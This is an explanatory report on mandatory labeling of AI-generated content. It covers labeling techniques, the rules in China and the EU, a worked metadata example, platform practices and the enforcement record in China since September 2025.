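# Mandatory labeling of AI-generated content in China, the EU and elsewhere

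## What AI labels are and who can be made to apply them

AI labels are notices or hidden signals that identify text, images, audio or video as produced by artificial intelligence. China's current labeling rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and the European Union's since 2 August 2026. India, South Korea and California also have rules. The laws differ in what they cover and whom they bind, but they rely on the same few techniques and share the practical problem of keeping the label intact as a file moves from the software that made it to the screen where someone sees it.

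A *visible label* is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture or a spoken warning at the start of a recording. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label content under EU law, uses the term "AI label" only for these notices. A *machine-readable mark* is a hidden signal that software can read. Chinese law makes the same distinction but calls the two types explicit and implicit labels. According to the English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), users can clearly perceive an explicit label, whereas a company adds an implicit label to the file data by technical means and users do not easily notice it.

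### The techniques

People can read a visible label without software and understand it with little explanation. But anyone can crop it out, or paste one onto a genuine picture.

*Metadata* is information stored in a file alongside the content. It can record which tool made the file, which company runs the tool, when the file was made and what happened to it afterwards. This history is the file's *provenance*. The best-known format is Content Credentials, the public name for signed records that follow the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature lets software check whether anyone has tampered with the record. However, the record can still be lost or removed, and a copy without it looks exactly like the original. Plain text in a chat window has nowhere to store metadata.

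A *watermark*, in the sense used here, is an invisible signal embedded in the pixels, sound or word choice of the content itself. It is harder to lose than metadata but usually carries less information, and the viewer needs the right detector to find it. A positive result links the content to one company's system, so a negative result does not rule out that another company's system made it. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that a watermark alone cannot give high confidence that a file is an exact copy of the one first marked, because someone may have altered it since. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the voluntary handbook for complying with the EU rules, says that text must be at least about 200 tokens long for even basic reliability. Tokens are the word fragments in which language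 models process text.

A *classifier* is software that guesses from the content alone whether AI made it, so it is the only one of these tools that can catch a file nobody marked. Its guesses can be wrong, especially on mixed material. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, from the policy newsletter ocpl (2026), cites commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on wholly AI-made images and 55 percent on real images that AI had partly altered. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider such detection mature enough in June 2026 to meet the EU's legal standard. They allow it as an optional extra, along with *fingerprinting*, in which a company keeps a condensed description of each output to compare with suspect files.

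### From the generator to the feed

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a fake video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and posted it to eight social platforms. Their article, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), traces the path of the video's AI label from Sora to the platforms.

The first chance to add a label comes when the system generates the file. OpenAI labeled Sora videos with a semi-transparent logo on the picture, Content Credentials in the metadata and an invisible watermark. The reporters found the Content Credentials in their file, including the words "Created using Generative AI". But subscribers to the "pro" plan could download some videos without the logo, and the version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor the metadata. The invisible watermark was the mark most likely to survive, but outsiders could not check for it because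 OpenAI kept the detector for internal use.

Downloading a file can remove its label. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to a different platform stripped the metadata. Editing is riskier. Taking a screenshot, changing the file format or re-exporting from editing software can each remove metadata, ocpl notes, because each creates a new file and the software doesn't have to copy the old metadata into it. Watermarks should survive better. Bontcheva and colleagues expect marking systems to withstand compression, cropping, rotation and even someone filming the screen with a camera, as far as that is technically feasible. Labels can also be added during editing, such as when an advertising agency places a visible "AI" icon on the finished clip.

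At upload, the platform can read any marks that remain in the file, ask the uploader, or run a classifier. According to YouTube, a video can get a notice because the creator declared the use of AI, YouTube's own AI tools made the video, the file contains valid Content Credentials showing that the entire video is AI-made, or YouTube added the notice itself. The Washington Times (2026) reported that YouTube expanded this last option in May 2026 by adding automatic detection. Creators who think the software is wrong can change their video's status, unless the label is based on metadata showing that the video is entirely AI-made or on the use of YouTube's own tools. These exceptions are sensible because a record of how a file was made is better evidence than a guess from its appearance.

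The last step is display. In the Post's test, all eight platforms removed the Content Credentials from the clip, and seven added no warning. YouTube, the eighth, put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where a viewer had to click to find them, and did not mention AI. The test covered a single video under a voluntary standard, which is not enough to establish how often platforms fail, but a larger audit in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, also found that labels appeared inconsistently. A viewer who saves the clip from a feed and posts it elsewhere starts the process again with a file that has already lost its metadata.

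### Origin and truth

A label gives information about how someone made a piece of content. Whether the content is true is a separate matter. An AI-generated diagram of the heart may be perfectly accurate, while a genuine photograph of a flood can mislead people if the caption gives the wrong year, and no AI label would apply to it. Bontcheva and colleagues are explicit on this point: the EU's visible labels concern artificial origin and are not meant to inform people about trustworthiness. Legality is separate too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), authorities must judge a labeled deepfake under criminal, trademark or copyright law exactly as if it had no label. (A *deepfake* is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real or plausible people, things or events and would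 falsely appear authentic.)

A missing label is much weaker evidence than a label. An unlabeled video may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no marks, or from an uploader who removed the marks. How much viewers can infer from a missing label depends on *coverage*, the share of AI-generated items that carry a label when people see them. If coverage is low, viewers can infer almost nothing, but they may still take a missing label as a sign of authenticity. Psychologists use the term *implied truth effect* for the tendency to believe unlabeled items more because other items are labeled.

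Labels also vary in how much certainty they express. China's rules require platforms to use one of three wordings, depending on the evidence. The platform must state that a file is AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, that it *might* be if only the uploader has declared it, and that it is *suspected* to be if the platform has found only traces of AI. A bare "AI" badge doesn't show viewers what evidence it is based on, or whether AI made the whole video or changed one face in it.

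### Who can be made to apply them

Lawmakers can place duties on five parties. The *provider* is the company that offers the AI system. The *app store* distributes the provider's software. In EU law, a *deployer* is a person or organisation, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency, that uses an AI system other than for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The *platform* is the service where people publish and spread content, and the *ordinary user* is anyone who posts there in a personal capacity.

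The choice of who must label AI-generated content matters because each party controls only part of the process between making a video and showing it to viewers. A provider can mark every file it generates, but the marks can be removed later. A platform decides what viewers see, but the files it receives may no longer contain any marks. The user knows how the video was made, but may have the strongest reason to hide it.

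China's labeling rules apply to providers, app stores, platforms and users. Under the mandatory standard that accompanies the rules, a company is a provider even if it offers AI generation only through a programming interface, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. OpenAI supplied Sora videos without a logo or metadata through this kind of interface.

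The EU's AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks and deployers to visibly label deepfakes and some published text. A private person who posts a deepfake they made on social media for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label it, but the tool's provider must still have marked the file. Platforms that only pass on other people's content have neither duty. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, but a platform that strips them, as all eight did in the Post's test, is not liable for it under the AI Act. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that a different law, the Digital Services Act, deals with platform-level risks. Some companies hold several roles. Google makes video generators and owns YouTube, and a firm that publishes deepfakes made with its own generator must both mark and label them.

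### What the labels are for

Lawmakers give three main reasons for labeling, and the reasons call for different labels.

The most familiar purpose of AI labels is to prevent deception. The European Commission lists impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale among the risks of AI-generated content. To prevent deception, a label has to be visible when someone encounters the content. A hidden mark helps only if software reads it and shows the result. Labels matter most on material that could fool people, so labeling obviously artificial cartoons adds little.

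Tracing the source of content is a prominent aim of labeling in China. Yu Yonghe, who heads the technology bureau of the country's internet regulator, wrote in February 2026 that labeling should establish which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where (in English in Geopolitechs, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, 2026). Investigators need an identifier that stays with the file, even on harmless-looking content, because they can't know in advance which files will matter. Chinese rules therefore require a hidden label on all AI-generated content, with the provider's name or code and a reference number, but a visible label only where content might confuse the public.

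Technical and storage limits have restricted this ambition. Yu acknowledges that watermarks are more robust, but Chinese regulators chose metadata because many smaller platforms could not manage the more complex technique. To save storage, the hidden label also keeps details of only the last platform that carried the file, so investigators cannot use it to trace the file's full path. The European Commission, by contrast, wants marks to show how content was made, not who made it, and its guidelines advise against processing information about the creator for this purpose. A label with enough information for a Chinese investigator could therefore raise privacy problems in Europe.

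The third aim is to protect trust in genuine material. As convincing fakes spread, a politician caught on tape can more easily dismiss the recording as AI-made, a benefit known as the *liar's dividend*. Marking fakes helps only indirectly, because an unmarked recording could be a fake that lost its mark. A signed record made by the camera is more direct because it gives the owner of a real recording evidence of its origin. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* says such tools are meant to help people determine whether content was captured by a camera or microphone, or generated or modified by AI. Neither China's 2025 rules nor the AI Act's labeling article requires anyone to sign authentic footage, so both laws serve this aim mostly indirectly.

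### Timeline

The early Chinese dates below follow ocpl's history of the rules.

- **1 January 2020:** China's audio-video rules of 2019 take effect. They require prominent labels on inauthentic recordings made with deep learning or virtual reality.
- **1 March 2022:** New Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to label synthetic content that they find without a label.
- **10 January 2023:** China's "deep synthesis" rules extend labeling to text, images and virtual scenes, and introduce the split between explicit and implicit labels.
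- **1 August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force, with its labeling duties due two years later.
- **14 March 2025:** Four Chinese agencies release the final labeling Measures, after a draft in September 2024, as Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (2025) records.
- **1 September 2025:** The Chinese Measures take effect.
- **10 June 2026:** The EU publishes its final code of practice, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).
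- **20 July 2026:** The Commission publishes its guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties.
- **2 August 2026:** Those duties begin to apply.
- **2 December 2026:** The grace period ends for generative systems that were on the EU market before 2 August. It covered only machine-readable marking and detection; deployers had to label deepfakes from August.

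## What China's labeling rules require

China's labeling rules are spread across several texts issued between 2019 and 2025, and a company has to read them together to know its duties. The best known, the Measures that took effect in September 2025, rely on older rules for some basic questions, including when a visible label is compulsory and what happens to a company that omits one.

### From the 2019 provisions to the 2025 Measures

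The 2019 provisions covered only online audio and video, so they did not apply to fabricated photographs or news articles. Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in 2021. They cover the systems that choose what people see, including news feeds, short-video recommendations and search rankings, as 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI law. The 2021 rules extended labeling duties to platforms, which had to label any synthetic content they found without a label. In the article that Geopolitechs translated, Yu Yonghe, the regulator's technology chief, starts his history of the labeling system with the 2021 rules and leaves out the 2019 provisions.

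The biggest step was 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), known in English as the deep synthesis provisions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with two ministries. The provisions put duties on the company that runs the generator. Article 16 requires a mark on everything the service produces, as long as the mark doesn't interfere with using the content. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the public might be confused, and Article 18 bans removing either. But the provisions did not specify what the mark should contain or where in the file it should go, so one company's software could not reliably read another company's mark.

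The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI, added labeling duties for services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures do not cover a company or university that develops or uses a generator without offering it to that public.

The 2025 Measures apply to companies covered by the algorithm, deep synthesis or generative AI rules. They require the hidden mark to be placed in the file's metadata, set out a procedure for platforms to sort uploads, and require app stores to check labeling before listing an app. Users must declare any AI-generated content they post. The Measures also provide a lawful way to obtain output without a visible label. A separate mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the measurements for labels, and companies had about six months to prepare for both. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese standards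 with the prefix "GB" bind companies almost as laws do, while those with "GB/T" are recommendations. Practical guides under the standard cover particular file types and tasks.

### When the label must be visible

A provider owes a visible label when its service is of a kind listed in Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions and could lead the public to confuse or misidentify something. The list includes:

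- chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person
- synthetic or imitated voices
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces and bodies
- immersive, realistic virtual scenes
- any other service that generates information or significantly alters it

The last item is so broad that the list excludes very little. An appendix to the standard, which is only informative, also names text-to-image tools, music generators and text-to-video tools as typical cases. Most cases therefore depend on the possibility of confusion, which neither the 2022 provisions nor the 2025 Measures define. A company whose model can produce both cartoons and convincing news photographs has an obvious reason to label everything. The CAC also supports broad labeling in one of the answers reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. It tells providers to put visible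 labels on generated text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes, without mentioning confusion, though another answer does include that condition. Where a service falls outside Article 17, its provider must still offer a labeling function and tell users about it.

The rules require the hidden mark even when the content is unlikely to confuse anyone. A visible label covers part of a picture or interrupts a recording, so it makes sense to require one only where it prevents a mistake. A few lines of metadata don't spoil the file. Platforms also depend on the metadata, which the CAC describes as a convenient way to recognise AI-generated content and as the basis for their own duty to warn the public. Investigators need the record too, even in files that look harmless.

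The Measures require a hidden mark in a file's metadata but only encourage watermarks. An answer on a chatbot's screen has no file metadata, so a paragraph copied from a chat window into an email can lawfully carry no hidden mark.

Some industries have additional rules. The CAC says separate labeling requirements for particular activities take precedence over the Measures, and the generative AI rules list news publishing, film and television production and the arts as fields that may have their own rules. In September 2026 the broadcasting regulator said at a press conference that radio, television and online programmes made with AI must carry a label, according to 第一财经's *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识* (2026).

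### What the visible label must look like

The Measures require only that labels be conspicuous and in an appropriate place. GB 45438-2025, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (国家标准化管理委员会, 2025), sets out rules specific enough for an engineer to check. Written and spoken labels normally need "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, together with a word for "generated" (生成) or "synthesised" (合成).

| Content | Form of the label | Where it goes | Minimum size or duration |
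|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Both elements in words, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but the font and colour must be legible |
| Image | Both elements in words | An edge or corner | Text height at least 5% of the image's shortest side |
| Audio | Both elements spoken at normal speed, or "AI" in Morse code | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None |
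| Video | Both elements in words | An edge or corner of the opening frame; optional repeats later | Text height at least 5% of the frame's shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Both elements in words | An edge or corner of the opening view; optional repeats later | Text height at least 5% of the view's shortest side |
| Chat window or similar interface | Both elements in words | Near the content, or elsewhere on the screen such as the top, bottom or background | Must stay on display |

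The letters "AI" alone are enough only as a corner mark on text. Yu compares that mark to the "TM" beside a trademark, which is recognisable but small enough not to disturb the reader. Clips too brief for a spoken warning can use the Morse signal for "AI" (short-long, short-short). The signal is clever, but a listener who has never heard of it will take it for a few beeps.

For a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the letters must be at least 54 pixels tall, which is easy to read on a phone. But a ten-minute video can meet the provider's two-second minimum with a notice at the start, which anyone who skips the opening will miss. The standard requires labels on text to have a legible font and colour, but sets no specific colour or contrast requirements for images and video. Pale letters against a pale sky could be rejected only under the general requirement that a label be conspicuous.

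A chatbot company can meet the labeling requirement on screen with a permanent line at the bottom of the window. Since that line isn't part of the content itself, a provider that lets people download, copy or export its output must make sure the exported file contains its own visible label.

### A generated photo, step by step

Suppose someone asks an AI service for a realistic photograph of a flooded street, and the result measures 1,536 by 1,024 pixels. Since the image could easily pass for news, it needs a visible label, such as "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in the lower right corner. The height of the characters must be at least 5% of the image's shorter side, which is 51.2 pixels here, so they must be at least 52 pixels high.

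ExampleAI must also write a record into the file's metadata, in a field whose name contains "AIGC", for "AI-generated content". With invented names and numbers, the record looks like this:

```
{"AIGC":{
  "Label":"1",
  "ContentProducer":"ExampleAI",
  "ProduceID":"IMG-000482",
  "ReservedCode1":"",
  "ContentPropagator":"ExampleAI",
  "PropagateID":"IMG-000482",
  "ReservedCode2":""}}
```

"Label" shows how certain it is that AI made the content, where 1 means that it did, 2 that it may have, and 3 that someone suspects it did. "ContentProducer" holds the provider's name or code, and "ProduceID" is the provider's unique number for this photo. The next two fields identify the platform that distributes the file and its number for the file. No platform has handled the photo yet, so ExampleAI repeats its own details there. The record contains neither the user's name nor the prompt. To find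 out who requested the photo, an investigator would have to take the ProduceID to ExampleAI, which must keep logs and must verify users' identities before letting them publish through its service.

The two reserved fields are for security information, such as a digital signature that would reveal tampering. Companies may leave them empty. Without such protection, anyone with a metadata editor can change the provider's name or turn a 1 into a 3, and the file will not show the change.

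The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted a guide to storing the record in image files on 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect. The guide covers JPEG, PNG, GIF, WebP, TIFF and HEIF, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*.

### How platforms sort uploads

When the user posts the flood photo, the platform must check for the metadata. If the record is intact and identifies the photo as AI-generated, the platform must put a conspicuous notice of this next to the post. It then adds its own name or code and content number to the record. Each file may contain only one record, so the platform's details replace those of any earlier platform, while the fields for the original provider remain available.

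Suppose instead that the user posted a screenshot of the photo, without the original metadata. If the user declares that the picture is AI-generated, the platform must add a notice telling the public that it may be. If the user doesn't declare it but the platform detects the "AI生成" in the corner, or some other trace of AI, the platform must describe the picture in the notice as suspected AI-generated content. In both cases the platform writes a new metadata record with its own details and a "Label" value of 2 or 3. It may be unable to recover ExampleAI's name and number, which were in the original metadata.

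This ranking of the evidence is a little odd. The person who made a picture usually knows best how they made it, yet their declaration that it is AI-generated gets only a "may be" notice. A picture with "AI-generated" written across the corner is treated only as suspected. Some caution is reasonable because people can make false declarations and paste labels onto genuine photographs, but they can also forge unsigned metadata, which leads to the most definite notice.

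The Measures also don't specify which notice a platform should give a file that arrives from another platform with a 2 or a 3 in its record. They cover files whose metadata clearly identifies them as AI-generated and files in which the platform finds no hidden label. The sensible reading would be that the receiving platform should repeat the earlier platform's "may be" or "suspected".

Sources disagree on whether platforms must actively search for AI content. Inside Privacy (2025), a law-firm blog, says the rules require platforms to set up mechanisms for detecting it. Yu writes that the rules don't require detection, in consideration of what platforms can technically do, and that the system combines users' declarations with traces that platforms identify. Yu's reading fits the wording better. Article 6 requires a platform to check metadata and prescribes a notice if the platform detects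 traces, but it sets no accuracy target and names no detection tool. A platform with a weak classifier, or none, can therefore miss a lot of unmarked material without clearly breaking the article.

### App stores and users

Before listing an app, app stores must ask the developer whether the app offers AI generation and, if it does, check the developer's labeling documents. The deep synthesis provisions already required app stores to check such apps' security assessments and registrations, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. App stores do not have to inspect what users later produce with the apps.

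Under Article 10, users who publish AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labeling function, even if they post only for fun. The platform must provide the function and remind users to declare such content.

Since May 2026, uploaders of short videos have had to choose one of six tags before they can post, according to 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026). The tags are fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion, and "no label needed", which is for recordings of real life and isn't shown to viewers. Uploaders could previously avoid declaring AI use by saying nothing, but now anyone who wants to hide it has to choose a false tag. The AI tag's wording, "contains AI-generated content", is slightly inconsistent with the Measures, which prescribe the less certain "may be" when the uploader's word is the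 only evidence.

The six tags supplement the 2025 rules. A year after the labeling requirements took effect in September 2025, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) still described them as part of the current framework.

### Getting output without a visible label

Article 9 of the Measures allows, but does not require, a provider to supply output without a visible label when a user asks for it. An advertising agency, for example, may not want "AI生成" printed across a draft poster, and a film editor can't use footage with a caption burned into every clip. Before supplying unlabeled output, the provider must make clear in the user agreement that the user takes on the duty to label and is responsible for how they use the content. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months.

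Those logs must record who received the unlabeled output, so that if an unlabeled fake later spreads, investigators can ask the provider who obtained it. The Chinese text includes this requirement (提供对象信息, "information on the recipient"), but the English version in AGORA refers only to "relevant logs".

The exemption covers only the visible label, so the file must still carry the metadata. It applies to delivery to the user, not to publication. The CAC's explanation says that users must declare the content as synthetic and add a visible label before they release it to the public. If the agency uploads its poster to Weibo with the metadata intact, Weibo has to add the "AI-generated" notice even if the agency forgets to. This safeguard can fail if the agency strips the metadata and doesn't declare the poster as synthetic. Six months is also a short time to keep a record meant for tracing fakes,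 since an old picture can resurface at any time.

### The ban on removing or forging labels

Article 10 prohibits organisations and individuals from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing the required labels, including those in metadata. It also prohibits supplying tools or services for doing so, such as a label-removing app. A separate clause bans improper labeling that harms other people's lawful rights and interests, which could include putting an "AI-generated" label on a rival's genuine product photos.

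The 2022 ban covers deleting, altering or concealing marks "by technical means" and doesn't mention malice, forgery or tools. The 2025 article is therefore broader in most respects, but it also makes intent matter. Someone who crops a photo to fit a frame and happens to cut off the label has probably not acted maliciously under the 2025 Measures. It is less clear whether an ordinary crop counts as "technical means" under the 2022 provisions.

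### Penalties

The Measures set no fines. Article 13 requires the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities to handle violations under other laws and regulations. The deep synthesis provisions are somewhat more specific, but they don't set amounts either. They provide for heavier punishment when the consequences are serious, police penalties when someone has breached public order rules, and prosecution when the conduct is a crime. If the authorities find a significant security risk, they can also order a provider to stop updating information, registering new users or offering other services until it has fixed the problem.

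Such a suspension could hurt a company more than a fine. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, and Article 12 of the Measures requires providers to submit labeling documents as part of those procedures. Officials can therefore examine a company's labeling without waiting for a complaint.

A case from March 2025 shows how the other laws apply to individuals. A user surnamed Xu generated a story about a celebrity who had supposedly lost a fortune gambling abroad, and spread it on several platforms. Xu received eight days of administrative detention, according to police findings summarised by Geopolitechs. The labeling Measures were not yet in force, and the punishment was for spreading a rumor that disrupted public order. Labeling the story would not have made it lawful, because the deep synthesis provisions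 forbid using deep synthesis services to make or spread fake news.

The effect of the labeling rules on private disputes is less settled. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese legal article, criticises the Measures for overlapping duties, uneven standards and a lack of rules on remedies. It also says that the effect of a missing label on a claim that AI-generated content infringed someone's rights is hard to determine, and argues against giving the labeling duty too much weight in such cases. The lack of remedies matters most for people whose genuine work is wrongly labeled. The 2022 provisions require AI providers to offer an appeals channel, but the 2025 Measures give a photographer no specific way to challenge a platform that has marked a real picture as suspected AI.

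## How China's rules have worked since September 2025

China's large AI companies had labels ready when the rules took effect. Zhipu AI put an "AI-generated" notice in its Qingyan chatbot and added a disclaimer to any text that users copy from it. SenseTime tagged its digital humans as AI-generated and gave business partners documentation to help them add their own labels. DeepSeek also announced compliance steps. These details come from the digest attached to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), which is itself labeled "AI generated, for reference only".

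Platforms had a harder job because most of the content they handle comes from other companies' software. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, launched its labeling functions on 1 September 2025, according to MLex's *Douyin, WeChat among major Chinese platforms to roll out AI labels* (2025). Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app known abroad as Rednote, gave users a three-step guide to tagging AI posts and reserved the right to add the tag itself. In August 2026 it extended the duty from posts to whole accounts, so virtual humans' accounts must be labeled as such, according to 新快报's *小红书AI治理规则升级* (2026).

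On 31 August 2026, Douyin published a notice about its first year under the rules. It had moved the AI declaration to the first screen of the upload process, and its software now suggests a declaration when a file's metadata points to AI. Some uploaders who declare nothing get a pop-up reminder. Viewers can report a video for lacking an AI label, and staff have reviewed older posts to add missing labels. The notice contains no figures for the share of AI videos that carry a label or for how often the detection software is wrong.

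In June 2026, reporters from the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, tried to post short videos on 12 platforms without choosing any of the six tags that had become compulsory the month before. Ten platforms made them choose one. JD and Baidu's publishing service, Baijiahao, let them post with one click, although both companies had been in the regulator's trial of the tags since March. The reporters checked only whether platforms required a tag, not whether uploaders choose tags honestly, which is much harder to test.

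### Campaigns and penalties

Most of the public enforcement record comes from campaigns. The CAC runs a series called Qinglang ("clean and bright"), aimed mainly at AI companies, platforms and app stores. The police run another, Jingwang ("cleaning the web"), against people who use AI to make and spread fake news. Zilan Qian, who studied the labeling system for the Oxford China Policy Lab, could not establish how the agencies coordinate or refer cases to each other. Researchers at the police ministry have noted that the two agencies' mandates overlap.

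The CAC announced a large action against unlabeled AI content in February 2026, more than five months after the rules took effect. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes it as the first major enforcement action disclosed since labeling became mandatory. The violations included invented stories, fake incidents and impersonations of public figures (TechNode, 2026), so the missing label was often only part of the offence.

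Two broader efforts followed. One dealt with tags on short videos, whether or not they were made with AI, and Yicai Global (2026) reported the results up to May. The other targeted misuse of AI applications and ran in two phases from April 2026. The regulator's account of the first phase, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), lists poor labeling among the targets, along with unregistered models, weak content filters and the deliberate poisoning of AI data. The second phase concentrated on harmful content, and Xinhua published the totals for that phase on 2 September. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) also gives figures for a campaign in spring 2025, before the labeling rules took effect.

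| Period | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Misuse of AI | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 | The Next Web |
| Announced February 2026 | Unlabeled AI content, much of it also false | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | TechNode |
| January–May 2026 | Short videos with labeling problems of any kind | Over 520,000 | Over 68,000 | Yicai Global |
| April–July 2026 | AI services with missing labels, registrations or safeguards | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | 中国网信网 |
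| July–September 2026 | AI-made falsehoods, vulgarity, impersonation and harm to minors | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Xinhua |

The rows overlap in time, so adding them up could count some cases twice. Only the February figures come from an action aimed specifically at unlabeled AI content. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes all 98,000 removals to missing AI labels. But China Daily reported in May that the CAC was also punishing accounts for posting news without a source and for passing off staged scenes as real, so the number of AI-label cases is probably lower. Some of these cases were fairly harmless, such as videos of dogs cooking and of primates protecting their young from crocodiles.

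All of these totals are small compared with the amount of content posted on the Chinese internet. Qian points out that people there upload more than 130 million videos a day, so the 960,000 items that officials removed in about two months of 2025 equal less than 1 percent of one day's uploads. The comparison is rough because some of the removed items were not videos, some were not unlabeled AI content, and many of the daily uploads presumably contain nothing generated by AI.

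The number of AI clips made is a closer comparison for the February 2026 removals. Chinese users made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). That is about 5.5 million a day, so the removals amount to a tenth of one average day's production. The total does not show how many clips were posted publicly.

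Removals rose from 960,000 in the first phase of the 2025 campaign to 6 million in the first phase of the follow-up campaign in 2026. Stricter checking could explain the increase, but so could growth in AI content, a longer phase or wider targets.

Campaigns also push companies to check more. Huawei added a review of AI registration and labeling to its app store during the first phase. By September, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had also tightened their vetting, and the stores were rechecking apps they had already listed. Rechecking can catch changes that developers make after the first check. Jiangsu province's regulator opened a channel for the public to report missing AI labels.

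The police publish fewer cases but describe them in more detail. In August 2026 they released 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several of which involved AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) summarises them. A man surnamed Xue in Henan province used AI to fake a video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. A man in Yangzhou claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting manoeuvre was AI-generated. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

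### ByteDance and the price of a clean picture

A visible label advertises the company whose tool made the content, but many customers want content without one. The rules let providers supply output without a visible label on request, under certain conditions, so each service can decide how easy to make the request. Qian compares three services from ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, and finds that each handles this differently.

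Dramart, a tool for making short AI videos, directs users to a label-free option and explains the legal requirements that come with it. Regulators seem to have intended something close to this, where a professional gets an unlabeled file and knows that the duty to label has passed to them. Dreamina, an image and video generator, gives free users labeled output and paying users unlabeled output. The rules don't prescribe a pricing model, so charging for the option isn't in itself a violation. But it lets customers pay to remove a warning meant for the public, and it bases an exemption that officials justified by professional need on whether the user subscribes. Qian cautions that how much providers earn this way is speculative.

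The third service, Seedance 2.0, is for users overseas, where the Chinese rules don't apply, and it leaves visible labels off by default. People in China can reach it through a virtual private network, make a clip and post it at home. The uploader and the Chinese platform then have their usual duties, but the clip has skipped the step where a Chinese provider would have had to mark it. Chinese regulators can do little about this on their own, because people can use foreign companies' generators in the same way.

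ByteDance has also had trouble with its domestic services. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that officials had summoned the operators of Dreamina, the video editor Jianying and Catbox, an app for creating virtual characters, for failing to label AI content effectively (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Xinhua lists the sanctions as inquiries, warnings, orders to fix the problems and unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible. These are mild for a company of ByteDance's size, although a public reprimand from the CAC can be serious for a business that needs its approval to launch new services. The case doesn't settle whether selling label-free output is acceptable.

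Xiaohongshu's business, by contrast, depends on users believing that they are talking to other people, and Qian argues that this is why it has gone well beyond what the state requires. From January to April 2026 it handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct. Over 800,000 of these were accounts that AI ran automatically, which is a different problem from a missing label. Nearly 150,000 were fake posts made with AI, or roughly one in 7,000 of all posts, since Xiaohongshu receives over 9 million a day. A platform that earns its money from traffic alone may have less reason to search for such misconduct as thoroughly.

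### Missed videos and wrongly accused artists

Unlabeled AI videos are still easy to find. A researcher from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found many on Xiaohongshu in February 2026, even though the company says it has a huge team of human reviewers. In early June, after the campaign against AI misuse had started, Qian found many more there and on WeChat's video channels. Both searches were informal, so they show that many unlabeled videos get through, but not what share.

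Nobody outside the companies appears to have measured coverage in China. Researchers could do so by posting a batch of AI-made test files to each platform and counting how many have a label when a viewer sees them, or by drawing a random sample of real posts and working out which ones AI made. Takedown totals don't measure coverage because they leave out both the videos that platforms missed and those that users labeled correctly. A total can be high whether coverage is very good or very bad. There is no official coverage target, and Qian describes the regulators' non-binding guidance on detection as vague.

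Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that the software flags posts they wrote themselves, especially posts that follow a popular template. This error is understandable, since formulaic human writing looks a lot like a language model's. Digital artists keep finding the notice "may contain AI" on their own drawings, and some now livestream themselves drawing to prove that the work is theirs. The rate of these errors is unknown, as is the rate of missed videos. A false label harms artists if buyers think machine-made pictures are worth less.

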